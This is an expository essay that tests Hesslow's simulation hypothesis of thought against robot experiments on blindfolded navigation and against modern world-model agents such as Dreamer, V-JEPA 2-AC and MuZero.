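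A small recurrent network controlled the robot. Eight inputs received the sensor readings, two outputs set the wheel speeds, and three hidden units lay between them. At each step the network also received a copy of the hidden units' previous activity. The researchers set the connection strengths by artificial evolution. They tested 150 versions of the network, kept the best 30, made copies of these with random changes, and repeated this for 500 generations.

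In the first experiment, the researchers selected networks for driving fast and straight without hitting anything. Good drivers appeared in fewer than 100 generations. In the second, the networks also had to predict all eight sensor readings one step ahead. The researchers picked the 60 best drivers from each generation, then the 30 best predictors from those 60. The resulting networks could still drive, though not always as smoothly as those from the first experiment.

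The third experiment, the blindfolded test, involved no further evolution. The researchers took the 20 best predictors from each maze. Each robot drove normally for 200 or 250 steps and then drove for 10 steps on its predictions alone. It then got its sensors back for 40 steps, and the cycle continued until it had completed five blind phases.

The test failed. The two robots that the paper describes in detail hit a wall only once between them, but they often came close and usually didn't start a turn when they should have. The activity in their networks kept changing, so they weren't just repeating their last movement. They missed turns because their predictions left out the readings that normally made them turn.

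One robot followed the wall on its right by keeping the two sensors on that side active. Its network predicted those two sensors fairly well. For one of them it predicted full activity all the time, which was usually correct. The network completely failed to predict three other sensors, whose activity signalled an obstacle ahead.

Ziemke, Jirenhed and Hesslow (2005), in *Internal simulation of perception*, blamed the short range of the sensors. The front sensors were active so rarely that a network made little error by predicting that their readings would stay the same. If a front sensor responds in 4 steps out of 100, a network that always predicts no response is right 96 per cent of the time but useless for steering, because it is wrong in the 4 steps when the robot needs to turn.

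The researchers concluded that their results were not evidence for or against Hesslow's hypothesis. This seems fair, because the people in Lee and Thompson's experiment had seen the whole room before they closed their eyes, while the robot could not detect a wall until it was one body width away. The researchers recommended more hidden units and longer-range sensors.

### Corridors with invisible walls

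Jirenhed carried out the next experiments in the autumn of 2001, and the full account appeared in 2005. The simulated Khepera now had a "rod sensor", which covered about 30 degrees and reached about 30 centimetres. It gave the network ten readings that changed gradually as the robot approached an object, which made them easier to predict than the old sensors' abrupt signals.

The robot's world was a square formed by four corridors. A rod stood just outside the end of each corridor. The walls were too low for the sensor to detect, so the robot had to avoid them by responding to the rods.

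Ziemke and colleagues tried several kinds of network and got the best results from two separate modules without memory. The movement module converted the ten readings into two wheel speeds. The prediction module used the readings and the wheel speeds to predict the next ten readings. In the two equations given earlier for Hesslow's loop, the movement module is the policy and the prediction module is the function that predicts the next perception.

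They evolved the movement module first, with the sensor on, using 200 networks in each generation and at least 10,000 generations. At every step a robot earned a score of

f = v_l + v_r − |v_l − v_r|

where v_l and v_r are the speeds of the left and right wheels. A speed of 1 means full speed forward, 0.5 means standing still, and 0 means full speed backward. The formula always equals twice the speed of the slower wheel. If the left wheel runs at 0.9 and the right at 0.7, the score is 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4, or twice 0.7. If both wheels run at 1, the score is 2. A robot that stands still earns 1, and one that spins on the spot with its wheels at 1 and 0 earns nothing. The scores accumulated over ten runs from random starting points, and a crash ended a run early. The best strategy was therefore to drive fast, turn no more sharply than necessary, and stay off the walls.

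The researchers then evolved the prediction module with the same formula, but blindfolded the robot so that the movement module received only predicted readings. They did not reward accurate predictions, but expected the predictions to capture something of the real readings anyway, because the movement module had evolved to respond to real ones. They could have corrected the earlier problem by giving more weight to the front sensors or to changing readings, but would have had to choose the weights by hand.

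### A blind lap

The best blindfolded robots drove a complete lap of more than 100 steps, including four well-timed turns. On a plot, their path is hard to tell apart from the one they took with the sensor on. Some robots kept going for hundreds of steps.

Many other attempts eventually ended in a collision. In one, the robot turned too early at the first corner and would soon have hit a wall. When the researchers removed the walls and let it continue, it drove around a square of almost the right shape, but at the wrong angle. The network could reproduce the course fairly well, but one early mistake put the whole lap out of place. Without sensors, the robot had no way to correct the mistake, whereas a person walking blindfolded might brush against the wall and change direction.

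Success also depended on how the robot drove with its sensor on. Some movement modules drove the robot straight at the rod and then turned it sharply, and the researchers never found a prediction module that worked with them. The successful robots all turned smoothly. Evolving the two modules together never produced a good result, although the researchers had expected the modules to adapt to each other.

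Surprisingly, none of the prediction modules produced readings that visibly resembled real sensor input, even when the blind robot guided by them took almost the same path as it did with real input.

### How the blind robot timed its turns

To find out how such different input could produce the same path, Ziemke and colleagues examined the five hidden units of one movement module. With the sensor on, the second hidden unit mostly controlled the turns. It drove the right wheel strongly and stayed active while a rod was in view. At the end of a corridor, the robot had turned so far that it lost sight of the rod. The unit then became less active, so the right wheel slowed and the robot turned right for five steps.

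In the blind lap, this unit was fully active throughout and did not contribute to the turns. The first and third hidden units, which both slow the right wheel, produced them instead. The turn lasted four steps rather than five, but the robot still ended up on nearly the same path.

The two kinds of input had to differ because of the design of the modules. During a normal turn, no rod is in view for several steps, and all ten readings stay at the same low level. Call this blank view *b*. If the prediction module reproduced the first of these steps accurately, its output would be *b*. The movement module would respond to *b* with certain wheel speeds, and the prediction module would use these to predict the next view. To be accurate, that view would have to be *b* again:

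predict(*b*, policy(*b*)) = *b*

But neither module has any memory, so the same input always produces the same output. The robot would keep predicting a blank view and never stop turning.

For the robot to end the turn, its input has to change from one step to the next even though the real view would not. Four of the ten self-generated readings did this by changing gradually where the real readings jumped, so they worked partly as a step counter. The traveller with a van behind her has the same problem. Hesslow proposed that she solves it with a sustained covert action, but the robot stored the missing information in the simulated view itself.

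### Whether this counts as simulated perception

The robot's self-generated input successfully replaced the real readings, but Ziemke and colleagues accepted that this input was perhaps too different from the real readings to be a simulation in a narrow sense. Hesslow's second assumption requires a simulated perception to resemble a real one, so on the most straightforward interpretation the robot does not satisfy it.

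They suggested that the robot's equivalent of a perception might instead be in the hidden units. The people in Lee and Thompson's experiment did not see the room with their eyes while they walked, so any resemblance to seeing it must have been further inside the brain. The activity of the first and third hidden units was roughly similar in the two laps, but the researchers noted that some similarity was likely anyway, because the hidden units had to produce similar wheel speeds. The second unit, which mattered most when the sensor was on, behaved quite differently when the sensor was off. The researchers ended by asking whether it makes sense to call such patterns perceptions, but did not answer.

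One could instead drop the requirement of resemblance. *Finding Your Way from the Bed to the Kitchen* reports that Gigliotta, Pezzulo and Nolfi argued in 2010 that a robot's internal simulation should be judged by whether it supports successful behaviour. The blind robot passes this test, but so would a robot with a timer that made it turn right every so many steps, and nobody would say that a timer simulates perception. The test does not distinguish the timer from the prediction module, even though the module does more, sending the movement module signals in place of sensor readings.

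The training probably explains much of the mismatch. Over thousands of generations, evolution could produce any signals that made the movement module turn at the right moment. On Hesslow's account, a person learns what follows an action by perceiving it, which should produce something like the original perception. Because no robot in these experiments learned from its own experience, the robot's strange input is weak evidence against his account of people, and its blind lap is weak evidence for it.

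### What the blindfold leaves out

The blindfolded robot's perceptions are simulated, if one accepts the word, but its actions are overt, so the experiment does not test Hesslow's first assumption. Disconnecting the wheels would not have changed the network's activity during the blind lap, because nothing from the outside world reached it. But the design has no mechanism for holding a movement back, which Murray Shanahan's later robot has, and no way to try out one action and then choose another.

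Hesslow has described these experiments more favourably than the results justify. In 2002 he wrote that experiments with robots had shown that simple associations between actions and their sensory consequences are enough for internal simulation. He cited the 2001 paper, whose blindfolded test had failed, and a 2002 report on the rod-sensor experiments. Ten years later, he cited the 2001 paper again, along with the 2005 paper, as showing that anticipation enables robots to navigate. Only the rod-sensor experiments show anything like this. Hesslow and Jirenhed have also used the robot in an argument about consciousness, claiming that it has an inner world.

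### Prediction or memory?

If the simulated input works partly as a counter, the blind robot may benefit from having a memory rather than from simulating perception. *Categorisation through internal simulation of perception and behaviour* (van Dartel, Postma and van den Herik, 2004) reports an experiment that bears on this.

Their simulated robot moved along the bottom row of a grid 20 squares wide while an object fell towards it at an angle. It had to catch objects two squares wide and avoid objects four squares wide, using four sensors that detected only whether something was above them. For the last few steps of each fall, the experimenters cut off the sensors. Some versions of the robot had extra outputs that fed back into their inputs and could replace the missing readings.

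Van Dartel and colleagues evolved robots with three kinds of network, two without memory and one recurrent. Feedback gave the networks without memory a small advantage when the sensors were off, but gave the recurrent networks no general advantage, apparently because they already carried information from one step to the next. The researchers concluded that the simulation hypothesis "may be too specific", since any kind of internal feedback might be enough to deal with things that are temporarily out of sight.

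The task took at most nine steps and required no planning, so Hesslow could reply that it hardly calls for thought. The researchers also didn't examine whether the signals fed back to the inputs resembled future sensor readings. If they didn't, even the robots that benefited from these signals may have been using them as a memory. The experiment weakens the blindfolded test more than the hypothesis, because it shows that a robot can cope for a while when its sensors are cut off without simulating perception.

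### Predictions that resemble real readings

In *Representation as Internal Simulation*, Svensson, Morse and Ziemke (2009) combined memory with training for accuracy. They simulated an e-puck, a round robot 70 millimetres across, in a square of four corridors. Its eight infrared sensors reached only about 6 centimetres, so in this respect the task was as hard as in 2001.

They used an echo state network, a pool of 150 units with fixed random connections. Each input sets off activity that fades over about 20 steps, so the state of the pool reflects the recent past. Training changes only the connections from the pool to the outputs. While a simple program drove the robot round the square, the network predicted the next sensor readings and wheel speeds. After each step it adjusted its output connections according to its error. Learning this way is much closer than evolution to how Hesslow thinks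 people learn to anticipate.

Svensson and colleagues then disconnected the sensors. In one version, the original program continued to steer, using the predicted readings. In another, the network's predicted wheel speeds controlled the robot. The predictions stayed close to the real readings for about 800 steps, or four laps. After that, the network still predicted a realistic series of walls and corners, but their timing no longer matched the robot's actual position.

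The researchers think the fading memory may explain why their robot's predictions resembled the real readings when those of the rod-sensor robot did not. The memory lasted longer than the robot went without detecting a corner wall, so the network did not need to encode a counter in its predictions. Rewarding accuracy must have mattered too, because a network is unlikely to produce realistic readings without that reward if unrealistic ones steer the robot equally well. The 2001 networks failed despite having a memory and a reward for accuracy, but their memory consisted of only three units.

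This robot meets Hesslow's requirement of resemblance in a simple environment. The researchers also mention success with corridors of different lengths and with an L-shaped course that has both left and right turns. However, the robot repeats a route it has already driven many times and has no goal to reach.

### Simulated moves in a puzzle

In *Symbol manipulation by internal simulation of perception and behaviour*, Van Dartel and Postma gave a simulated robot a harder task, the Tower of London puzzle with its three coloured balls. They compared two recurrent networks on a standard set of 12 problems. One could only make real moves, while the other had extra outputs for simulated moves. After each simulated move, the second network received as additional input the "expected state", the arrangement of balls that would result from really making that move.

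After 50,000 generations, the best networks of both kinds solved at least 95 per cent of the problems, but those with simulated moves needed significantly fewer real moves. Their pattern of performance was also closer to that of people who took the same test.

The robot can simulate a move without making it, which looks like good evidence for Hesslow. But when van Dartel and Postma examined what the network simulated while solving one of the problems, most of the expected states either matched the current arrangement of the balls or never occurred during the solution. Just before the last move, the network produced the final arrangement eight times. They think this repetition built up enough activity to trigger the move.

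So the simulated moves helped, but mostly not by showing the robot what would happen next. This also calls for caution in research on people, because activity in their motor and sensory areas during the puzzle might help in a similar way without forming a chain of imagined moves.

### Telling a dead end from a passage

A robot that stands still while it simulates a journey is more like the traveller with her eyes closed. Hoffmann built one, described in *Perception through Visuomotor Anticipation in a Mobile Robot*, that could detect whether there was a way through a group of obstacles. It was a real four-wheeled robot, and a camera pointed at a curved mirror gave it a view in all directions.

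The robot first drove at random among bricks wrapped in red paper, taking a picture every two seconds. Hoffmann reduced each picture to 40 by 40 pixels and trained a separate small network to predict each pixel. Each network's input was the patch of the previous picture around its pixel and the two wheel speeds. A predicted picture could then be used as input for predicting the next one.

Errors accumulated so quickly that the predicted pictures became useless after a few steps. Hoffmann therefore added a program that corrected each picture by making every part of it more like the pictures in the training set. With too little correction, false obstacles appeared out of the noise and blocked real passages, while too much correction sometimes made real obstacles vanish, so that dead ends seemed to have an exit.

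For the test, the robot stood in front of an arrangement of bricks and took one picture. It then simulated driving forward while avoiding the bricks. The robot classified the arrangement as a dead end if the simulated journey ended with the way blocked, and as a passage if it ended in open space. Hoffmann tried 16 arrangements with each of six training runs. In four runs, the robot classified all 16 correctly. It mistook one passage for a dead end in another run, and four passages for dead ends in the remaining one.

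The robot could also judge distance by counting the simulated steps needed to reach an obstacle. The number increased in proportion to the real distance, at close to the expected rate. The robot could therefore treat distance as how long an obstacle would take to reach, without a separate measurement in centimetres.

Hoffmann's robot meets two of Hesslow's requirements that the rod-sensor robot did not. Its wheels stay still during the simulation, and the predicted pictures look like what the camera would have recorded. Hoffmann doubted that the robot could have followed a long simulated route without new pictures, because the predictions contained small errors and the wheels didn't run at exactly the commanded speed. A simulation can therefore be accurate enough to judge whether a route exists even if the robot needs new pictures to follow it.

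But the robot had not learned how to respond to the pictures. Hoffmann wrote the steering rules by hand and chose in advance what kind of journey the robot would simulate. He also tested a version that searched for an exit by exploring left and right turns and going back when a path failed, which Hesslow's loop cannot do. It worked fairly well if the search was neither too shallow nor too deep, but it took about 8,000 prediction steps to classify the 16 arrangements, compared with 265 for the simple journey. At about a tenth of a second per step, that is 13 minutes instead of 27 seconds. Hoffmann considered such a search biologically implausible.

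In *Detecting Affordances by Visuomotor Simulation*, Schenck, Hasenbein and Möller (2016) replaced the hand-written steering rules with learned ones. They first taught a similar robot to predict how each obstacle's width and position in the picture would change when the robot moved. The robot then simulated many short journeys from real starting positions, and the researchers used the first step of the straightest collision-free journey as an example of what to do. A network trained on a large number of these examples learned to choose the robot's movements.

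To classify an arrangement, the robot simulated several longer journeys and counted the arrangement as a corridor if any of them led through. It reliably distinguished corridors from dead ends. Schenck and colleagues also made the predictions easier by describing each obstacle with a few numbers instead of predicting every pixel. After 50 simulated steps, the predicted direction of an obstacle was wrong by about 8 degrees on average. This description works well for coloured cylinders on a laboratory floor, but someone has to decide beforehand which features matter. The world models in more recent AI systems learn such compressed descriptions.

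### From the bed to the kitchen

Unlike these robots, the apartment robot of 2016 combined parts of familiar routes into a new one, as the traveller does when she imagines walking from the station to the market. It was a simulated Kompaï, a robot designed to work in people's homes, with a laser scanner that measured distances across a 270-degree arc.

A person used a joypad to drive the robot four times along each of three routes, from the storage room to the kitchen, from the bed to the television, and from the bathroom to the lift. The robot learned rules from these demonstrations about which combinations of laser readings and movements usually follow which others. If the latest combination could lead to several results, the robot learned a longer rule that also took earlier combinations into account. The same rules supplied both the next movement and the next perception.

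The researchers then tested the robot from each of the three starting points with each of the three goals. Only three of these nine routes had been demonstrated. A goal signal kept the rules from one demonstrated route at full weight and reduced the rules from the other routes to a tenth of their weight, so the robot could begin on one route and switch to another where they overlapped.

The robot attempted each route 20 times by driving and 20 times covertly. In a covert run, it stayed where it was and used its scanner only for the first reading. Its rules generated everything after that.

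| How the run ended | Driving | Covert |
|---|---|---|
| At the correct goal | 65% | 75% |
| At one of the other goals | 29% | 7% |
| At no goal | 6% | 18% |

The robot reached the right goal more often when it only simulated the journey, though it also got lost more often. The researchers link its greater success in reaching the right goal to smaller prediction errors in the covert runs, and suggest that this may help explain why mental practice is useful to athletes. But in a covert run the robot never receives an unexpected reading from the outside world, so it may reach the kitchen by a route that would fail in the real apartment. Scoring was also less objective for the covert runs, because the researchers had to identify where each run ended by looking at plots of the simulated readings.

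They had expected simulated journeys to take about as long as real ones, as imagined walks do in people, but the durations differed significantly. In a typical run from the storage room to the television, the simulation took 30 seconds and the real journey took 18. The simulation was slower at leaving the storage room, which took 17.5 seconds instead of 4. Many rules matched the readings there, so the simulated view probably kept shifting between possibilities. When the robot really drove, this uncertainty did little harm because each movement brought a new reading.

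The simulated trip from the bed to the lift lasted 18 seconds instead of 29. The view on leaving a doorway was very similar to the view near the lift, so the simulation jumped from one to the other and skipped the corridor between them.

The researchers suggest looking for the same distortions in people. If they are right, an imagined walk should take too long where a person finds the surroundings hard to picture, and too little time where two places on the route are easy to confuse. This would test Hesslow's hypothesis better than showing that imagined and real walks take the same time. Pylyshyn's appeal to tacit knowledge can explain matching times, but tacit knowledge would not lead people to skip a corridor in imagination because the doors at either end look alike.

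## Whether planning systems think in Hesslow's sense

The apartment robot learned its rules from twelve demonstrations and simulated trips through a single home. Engineers now train neural networks, called world models, to predict how a video game or a robot's surroundings will change, and use the predictions for practice or planning. Most world models compress a situation into an internal code, called a latent state, and predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. Feeding the predictions back in with further actions produces a rollout, a sequence of predicted states that looks very much like a simulation chain.

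Engineers themselves compare planning systems with human thought. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) introduces its subject with people's ability to simulate mentally what would happen if they took a particular action. It bases its account of human reasoning on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions, which concerns what a reasoner can work out and leaves open how a brain or a machine does it. Hesslow's hypothesis concerns the mechanism, so a system may predict very well without working the way he describes.

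### A checklist

A world model that takes actions into account already does what Hesslow calls anticipation, because it has learned which state follows an action. The rest of his hypothesis asks for more:

1. The system selects an action and withholds it. The action should be one that it would carry out if nothing held it back.
2. The predicted state is of the kind that perception produces, so that the system can respond to both in the same way.
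3. The parts that handle real actions and perceptions also handle imagined ones.
4. Each predicted state prompts the next action.
5. No separate agent starts the simulation, inspects the results and chooses among them.

Hesslow never drew up such a list, and he doesn't give every item on it equal weight. He calls the use of the same machinery essential. The absence of an inner agent partly describes everyday thought, in which whatever a person happens to see sets off the next simulation.

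The list doesn't require the simulation to be useful. Hugo Gravato Marques and Owen Holland made usefulness part of their definition of functional imagination. *A Modelling Framework for Functional Imagination*, which they presented with Richard Newcombe in 2008, defines it as an embodied agent's ability to simulate its own behaviour, predict what it would sense as a result, and benefit from doing so. They named five components that might be both necessary and sufficient for it. Marques and Holland published a further analysis in 2009. As Schenck and colleagues summarise it, a system needs covert motor states, internally generated sensory states, a way to predict future sensory states, goals, and mechanisms for evaluating sensory states and selecting actions.

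Marques and Holland, like Hesslow, require covert actions and simulated perceptions. They also require goals, evaluation and selection, which Hesslow's loop lacked when the player of the ball puzzle had to abandon a bad line of moves. Unlike Hesslow, they don't require a system to imagine with the parts it uses for acting.

*An anthropomimetic robot with imagination* (Marques, Knight and colleagues, 2008) describes CRONOS, a robot that imitates the human skeleton and muscles. It has 42 degrees of freedom and elastic drives, so its movements are very hard to predict. The researchers therefore built SIMNOS, a detailed physics-based model of the robot inside a computer model of its surroundings. To knock down an object on a table, CRONOS tried out possible actions on SIMNOS, evaluated the pictures of the results with its own sensory system, and then carried out an action that had worked in the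 simulation.

Marques and colleagues treat such a forward model as a more general version of Hesslow's anticipation. But SIMNOS is in effect a second robot that engineers built by hand. CRONOS has functional imagination, and it looks at imagined results as it looks at real ones. However, its motor system plays no part in working out those results, so it isn't doing what Hesslow says brains do.

Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, recommends the same general design, in which a robot carries a simulator of itself and its current surroundings and uses it to predict the outcome of each of several possible actions. Gan (2025), in *Imagination-Based Artificial Intelligence*, defines a class of systems by their use of internal simulation to identify affordances, meaning what an object allows an agent to do. Gan reports that these systems have matched deep-learning systems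 while needing less data. Schenck's robot, which judged whether it could pass through a group of obstacles, fits Gan's definition well.

### How Dreamer learns from imagined experience

Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed a series of agents called Dreamer, which learn to act inside a world model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023; later version published in *Nature*, 2025) describes the third version. Dreamer 3 learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, from controlling simulated robots to playing video games. In Minecraft, a game in which players dig, gather materials and make tools, it was the first agent to find diamonds without human examples or a staged series of lessons.

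Four equations describe how it perceives, predicts and acts:

h(t) = f(h(t−1), z(t−1), a(t−1))

z(t) ~ q(z | h(t), x(t))

ẑ(t) ~ p(z | h(t))

a(t) ~ π(a | h(t), z(t))

The sign ~ means that the program draws a value at random, using the probabilities on the right.

The recurrent state h(t) is a running summary of what has happened. It depends on the previous state and the last action, so it can retain information about a tree that the agent has just turned away from. This is how Dreamer handles the problem of the van behind the traveller. The encoder, q, combines the summary with the current image x(t) to infer z(t), a code for what the agent is now looking at. The predictor, p, produces a code of the same form, ẑ(t), without using the image. The policy, π, chooses an action from the summary and the code.

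During play, Dreamer uses the encoder's z. In a rollout, it uses the predictor's ẑ instead and changes nothing else. In Hesslow's loop, h and z together are the perception s, and the policy has the same job as before. Dreamer predicts by updating h with the chosen action and then drawing ẑ.

Hafner and colleagues train the predictor to assign roughly the same probabilities to the possible codes as the encoder does after processing the image. Training ignores differences below 1 nat, or about 1.44 bits. A second adjustment, with a tenth of the weight, makes the encoder's codes easier to predict. Training therefore makes Dreamer's imagination more like its perception, which is the only kind of learning Hesslow describes, but it also changes perception slightly to match imagination.

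The network's decoder can turn the codes back into images. In one demonstration, Dreamer received five images from a maze and a list of the actions that followed, and predicted the next 45 images without seeing any of them. Hoffmann's robot, by comparison, needed a program to correct each predicted picture.

Dreamer's policy never uses the decoded images. As *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) explains, it learns from sequences of latent states rather than pixels. The decoder's main use is in training, where having to reconstruct the image forces the latent codes to retain enough information about it. Hesslow compared imagery to a television, but his account had to work without an inner viewer. Dreamer has no inner viewer either, and it doesn't need to produce images during a rollout.

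#### Reward and punishment in a rollout

Each rollout starts from a situation in Dreamer's stored experience and predicts only 16 steps ahead. Rewards after that still matter. Dreamer discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step, so a reward 16 steps away counts for 0.997¹⁶, or about 95 per cent, of an immediate one. A separate network, the critic, therefore estimates the rewards that would come after the rollout ends.

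Training also judges the actions against the critic's predictions. If the critic predicted a total reward of 4 from some point and the estimate from the rollout is 6, training makes the action chosen there more likely. If the estimate is 3, the action becomes less likely. This is very similar to Hesslow's proposal about learned emotions, except that Dreamer uses a number instead of an emotion.

But when Dreamer plays, it draws each action from its policy "without lookahead planning". It keeps learning from rollouts during play, but these start from stored situations and affect its next move only through what the policy has already learned. Dreamer is closer to an athlete who rehearses a movement the night before and then performs it without thinking than to the traveller working out her route.

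Suppose that a Dreamer agent went through the same experiment as the rats that avoided the dark box. It would explore the maze and then receive shocks in a separate dark chamber. If its training stopped at that point, its policy at the junction would stay the same, and it would turn left toward the dark box as readily as before. If training continued, some rollouts would start from the junction and lead to the dark box, where the agent would predict something bad. Its policy would then change before it returned to the maze.

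The second case matches what the rats did, so they may have simulated between the shocks and the test, whereas Hesslow describes them simulating at the junction. Experimenters could test this by disrupting the rats' replay of past routes during that interval. If the rats rehearse in advance, as Dreamer does, they should turn left about as often as they did before the shocks. If they simulate at the junction, the disruption should make little difference.

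#### Dreamer 4

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, rely even more on imagined practice. Their agent, Dreamer 4, found diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recordings, without playing the real game during training. Reaching a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

Training had three phases. The researchers first trained the world model to predict video, using recorded actions where they had them. They then trained it to predict which action a player would take and what reward would follow. Finally, they trained the policy in rollouts, updating only the policy and the critic while keeping the world model fixed. They used the critic only to determine whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, so a slightly better result counted as much as a far better one.

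Acting and imagining share more machinery in Dreamer 4 than in Dreamer 3. A single large transformer network predicts what will happen, and the policy is a small addition that reads the transformer's internal activity. Information about the task can reach the policy but can't flow back into the predictions. Otherwise the model might learn that an agent looking for diamonds tends to find them, and predict diamonds whatever the agent did. The task can therefore influence the imagined future only through the actions the policy selects. The same is true of Hesslow's chain if preparing an action is the only thing that calls up its result, though in people a wish may well affect what they imagine.

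Hafner and colleagues also tried to stop errors from building up by slightly corrupting the earlier frames that the model receives, so that it learns to cope with small flaws in its own predictions. A traveller who has only walked with her eyes open gets no such training, unless she has often imagined her routes and then checked what she imagined.

### A robot arm that searches before it moves

A system built on V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, simulates when it has to act. V-JEPA 2's encoder turns video into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that describe the video's content. During training, researchers hide parts of a video and the model predicts the embeddings of those parts. Because it predicts embeddings rather than pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes this as a shift from generative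 to predictive learning.

The model first learned from more than a million hours of internet video, which shows what tends to happen but not what a robot's actions can cause. The researchers then trained an action-conditioned version, V-JEPA 2-AC, on 62 hours of robot arm recordings from the public Droid dataset. Dreamer 4 also learned mostly from video without recorded actions. Hesslow concentrates on what people learn by moving and seeing what happens, but he also allows that one perception can call up another directly. These systems suggest that such links could supply most of what a simulation needs.

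The researchers give V-JEPA 2-AC an image of a subgoal, such as the gripper holding a cup. The system searches for actions whose predicted result has an embedding close to the subgoal's. It tries many random action sequences, keeps the best, tries variations on those, and repeats this several times. The arm makes the first movement of the best sequence, the camera takes a new picture, and the search begins again.

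A made-up example with embeddings of only two numbers shows how one decision works. Let s₁, the embedding of the present view, be (2, 7), and let the subgoal be (8, 3). The system compares three movements as candidates for r₁, and the predictor gives the resulting view, s₂, for each:

| r₁ | Predicted s₂ | Distance from (8, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Move right | (6, 6) | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Move down | (2, 3) | 6 + 0 = 6 |
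| Move right and down | (6, 4) | 2 + 1 = 3 |

The arm moves right and down. Until then, all three movements were withheld actions with simulated results, much as Hesslow describes.

The resemblance ends when the system plans two movements in a row. On Hesslow's account, the simulated s₂ prompts r₂. In the search, the program proposes r₁ and r₂ together before it has predicted s₂, and then scores the outcome. A predicted view of a cup affects only the score, and therefore which sequences the program varies in the next round. It doesn't make the system prepare to grasp the cup.

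According to *V-JEPA 2* (2025), V-JEPA 2-AC could grasp and move objects in places that were new to it. *World Models* adds that this worked on physical Franka robot arms without training on the particular task and without any reward. The system can therefore apply its knowledge to a new goal at once, whereas Dreamer's policy has to be trained on its tasks beforehand. But V-JEPA 2-AC handles only the lower levels of a task. People choose the subgoals, which is the division into stages that Hesslow assigns to the front of the frontal lobes.

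### MuZero and the state of the field

The best-known earlier system that planned with a learned model was DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, which mastered Go, chess, shogi and many Atari games without being given their rules. Before each move, it built a tree of simulated continuations. At each simulated position, a network identified promising moves and estimated the chance of winning, and a search program used both to choose which line to explore next. MuZero therefore ran simulations while choosing a move, and the states it predicted helped to prompt further simulated actions.

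MuZero's designers trained its predicted states only to give the right rewards, values and moves. The states did not have to resemble the encoding that MuZero would compute from the real next position, let alone the position itself. MuZero thus does on a larger scale what the rod-sensor robot did when it navigated using simulated readings that looked nothing like real ones. *MuDreamer* (2024) takes Dreamer partway in this direction by removing the need to reconstruct the image.

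Researchers still used Dreamer 3 and V-JEPA 2 as standard examples in mid-2026. The paper on Pong calls Dreamer 3 representative of agents that learn in latent space, and *World Models* presents V-JEPA 2 as the current form of its approach. The table compares these systems with Schenck's 2016 robot, whose designers had Hesslow's work in mind.

| Requirement | Dreamer 3 and 4 | V-JEPA 2-AC | MuZero | Robot of Schenck and colleagues |
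|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action selected but withheld | Yes: in rollouts, actions go only to the world model | Yes: the arm makes only the first movement of the best sequence | Yes: it plays one move after imagining many | Yes: it stands still while simulating |
| Predicted state like a perceived one | Yes: the predictor learns to match the encoder | Yes: it predicts the encoder's embeddings | Not required | Yes: it predicts the obstacle measurements that its camera provides |
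| Same machinery for acting and imagining | Mostly: only the encoder drops out | Little: it has no policy to reuse | Partly: one network assesses real and imagined positions | Partly: it has a separate predictor |
| Predictions prompt actions | Yes | No: the program proposes whole sequences | Partly: the search program can overrule the suggestions | Yes: each predicted view triggers a command |
| No separate agent | Partly: each rollout runs by itself, but a program starts it and learns from it | No | No | Partly: a program starts the sequences and checks their outcomes |
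| *Simulates when it has to decide* | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row isn't one of the five requirements, but a system that lacks the property it describes can satisfy most of them and still never think before it acts. Dreamer has the kind of chain Hesslow describes but doesn't use it to make decisions. V-JEPA 2-AC does base its decisions on simulation, but without such a chain. The 2016 robot has both, though it chose only between moving 10 centimetres forward and turning 15 degrees left or right.

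### Are latent states perceptions?

Dreamer's policy has no access to the world except through latent states. It receives h and z when an image arrives, and h and the predicted ẑ when none does. Someone could object that predicting a latent state isn't simulating a perception, because a list of numbers is nothing like the sight of a cup. That objection would be fair if the system perceived in some other way and the latent state summarized the result.

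The evidence about human imagery also weakens this objection. Imagining resembles seeing mainly in the higher visual areas. Northwestern University's *Imagination is more than sensory replay* (2026) reports a study that links imagery more to the brain systems that interpret what people perceive than to a replay of sensation. If so, an imagined flight of steps enters the process at a late stage, as ẑ does in Dreamer. Hesslow's description of simulated perception as activity in sensory cortex fits this evidence less well than the broader idea that the brain reuses some of what seeing produces.

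Hesslow's hypothesis requires simulated perceptions to prompt the same responses as real ones, and Dreamer offers unusually good evidence of this. The traveller learned to respond to real steps and applies this to imagined ones, whereas Dreamer's policy learns entirely from predicted states and then has to respond to states that the encoder derives from real images. If the two kinds of state differed in ways that mattered, the policy would fail in the real game, but it succeeds in over 150 tasks. The rod-sensor robot doesn't provide such evidence, because evolution could adjust its predictions to suit a steering network that was already finished.

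A strong agent can have a weak world model, as the title of the Pong paper indicates, so success in the game doesn't prove that every prediction is good. A policy needs only the features of the predicted state that affect its choices, so it could do well even if the rest were wrong. The same may be true of people, who can plan a route well while imagining the shop fronts inaccurately.

### Who runs the simulation?

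No inner agent directs the chain in Hesslow's account, whereas a program controls when Dreamer's rollouts begin and end and then adjusts the policy. The adjustments need not conflict with his account, because they follow a learning rule, and brains also change their connections according to how things turn out. When a rat learns to avoid a lever, for example, some process in its brain weakens the response, and nobody regards that process as an inner agent. The choice of starting point is harder to reconcile with Hesslow's account, because Dreamer draws old situations from a store, while his simulations begin with whatever the person is perceiving or has just imagined.

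In V-JEPA 2-AC and MuZero, the search program proposes alternative actions, records how each turned out in simulation, discards the poor ones and returns to the starting point. It is a separate process that manages the simulation, which Hesslow's theory does not allow for. It is not a homunculus, though, because it sorts numbers by size and there is nothing mysterious about how it works.

Hesslow's theory has no counterpart to the planner's search program, which may count against the theory as much as against the systems. The player of the ball puzzle needs something similar to that program. If people turn out to have such a mechanism, a planner with a search program resembles them in a respect that Hesslow left out. But it would be wrong to credit the planner's success to his loop, since much of that success comes from the search.

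A related objection is that a person follows one train of thought at a time, while these systems run many rollouts at once. Hesslow already allows several actions to be prepared together, as in his example of the red ball. Schenck and colleagues go further, suggesting that people recognise what an object is good for by running many simulated sequences in parallel, below awareness. Dreamer 4 learns from many rollouts at once, but it starts only one from each recorded situation, so they aren't alternative continuations of the same situation.

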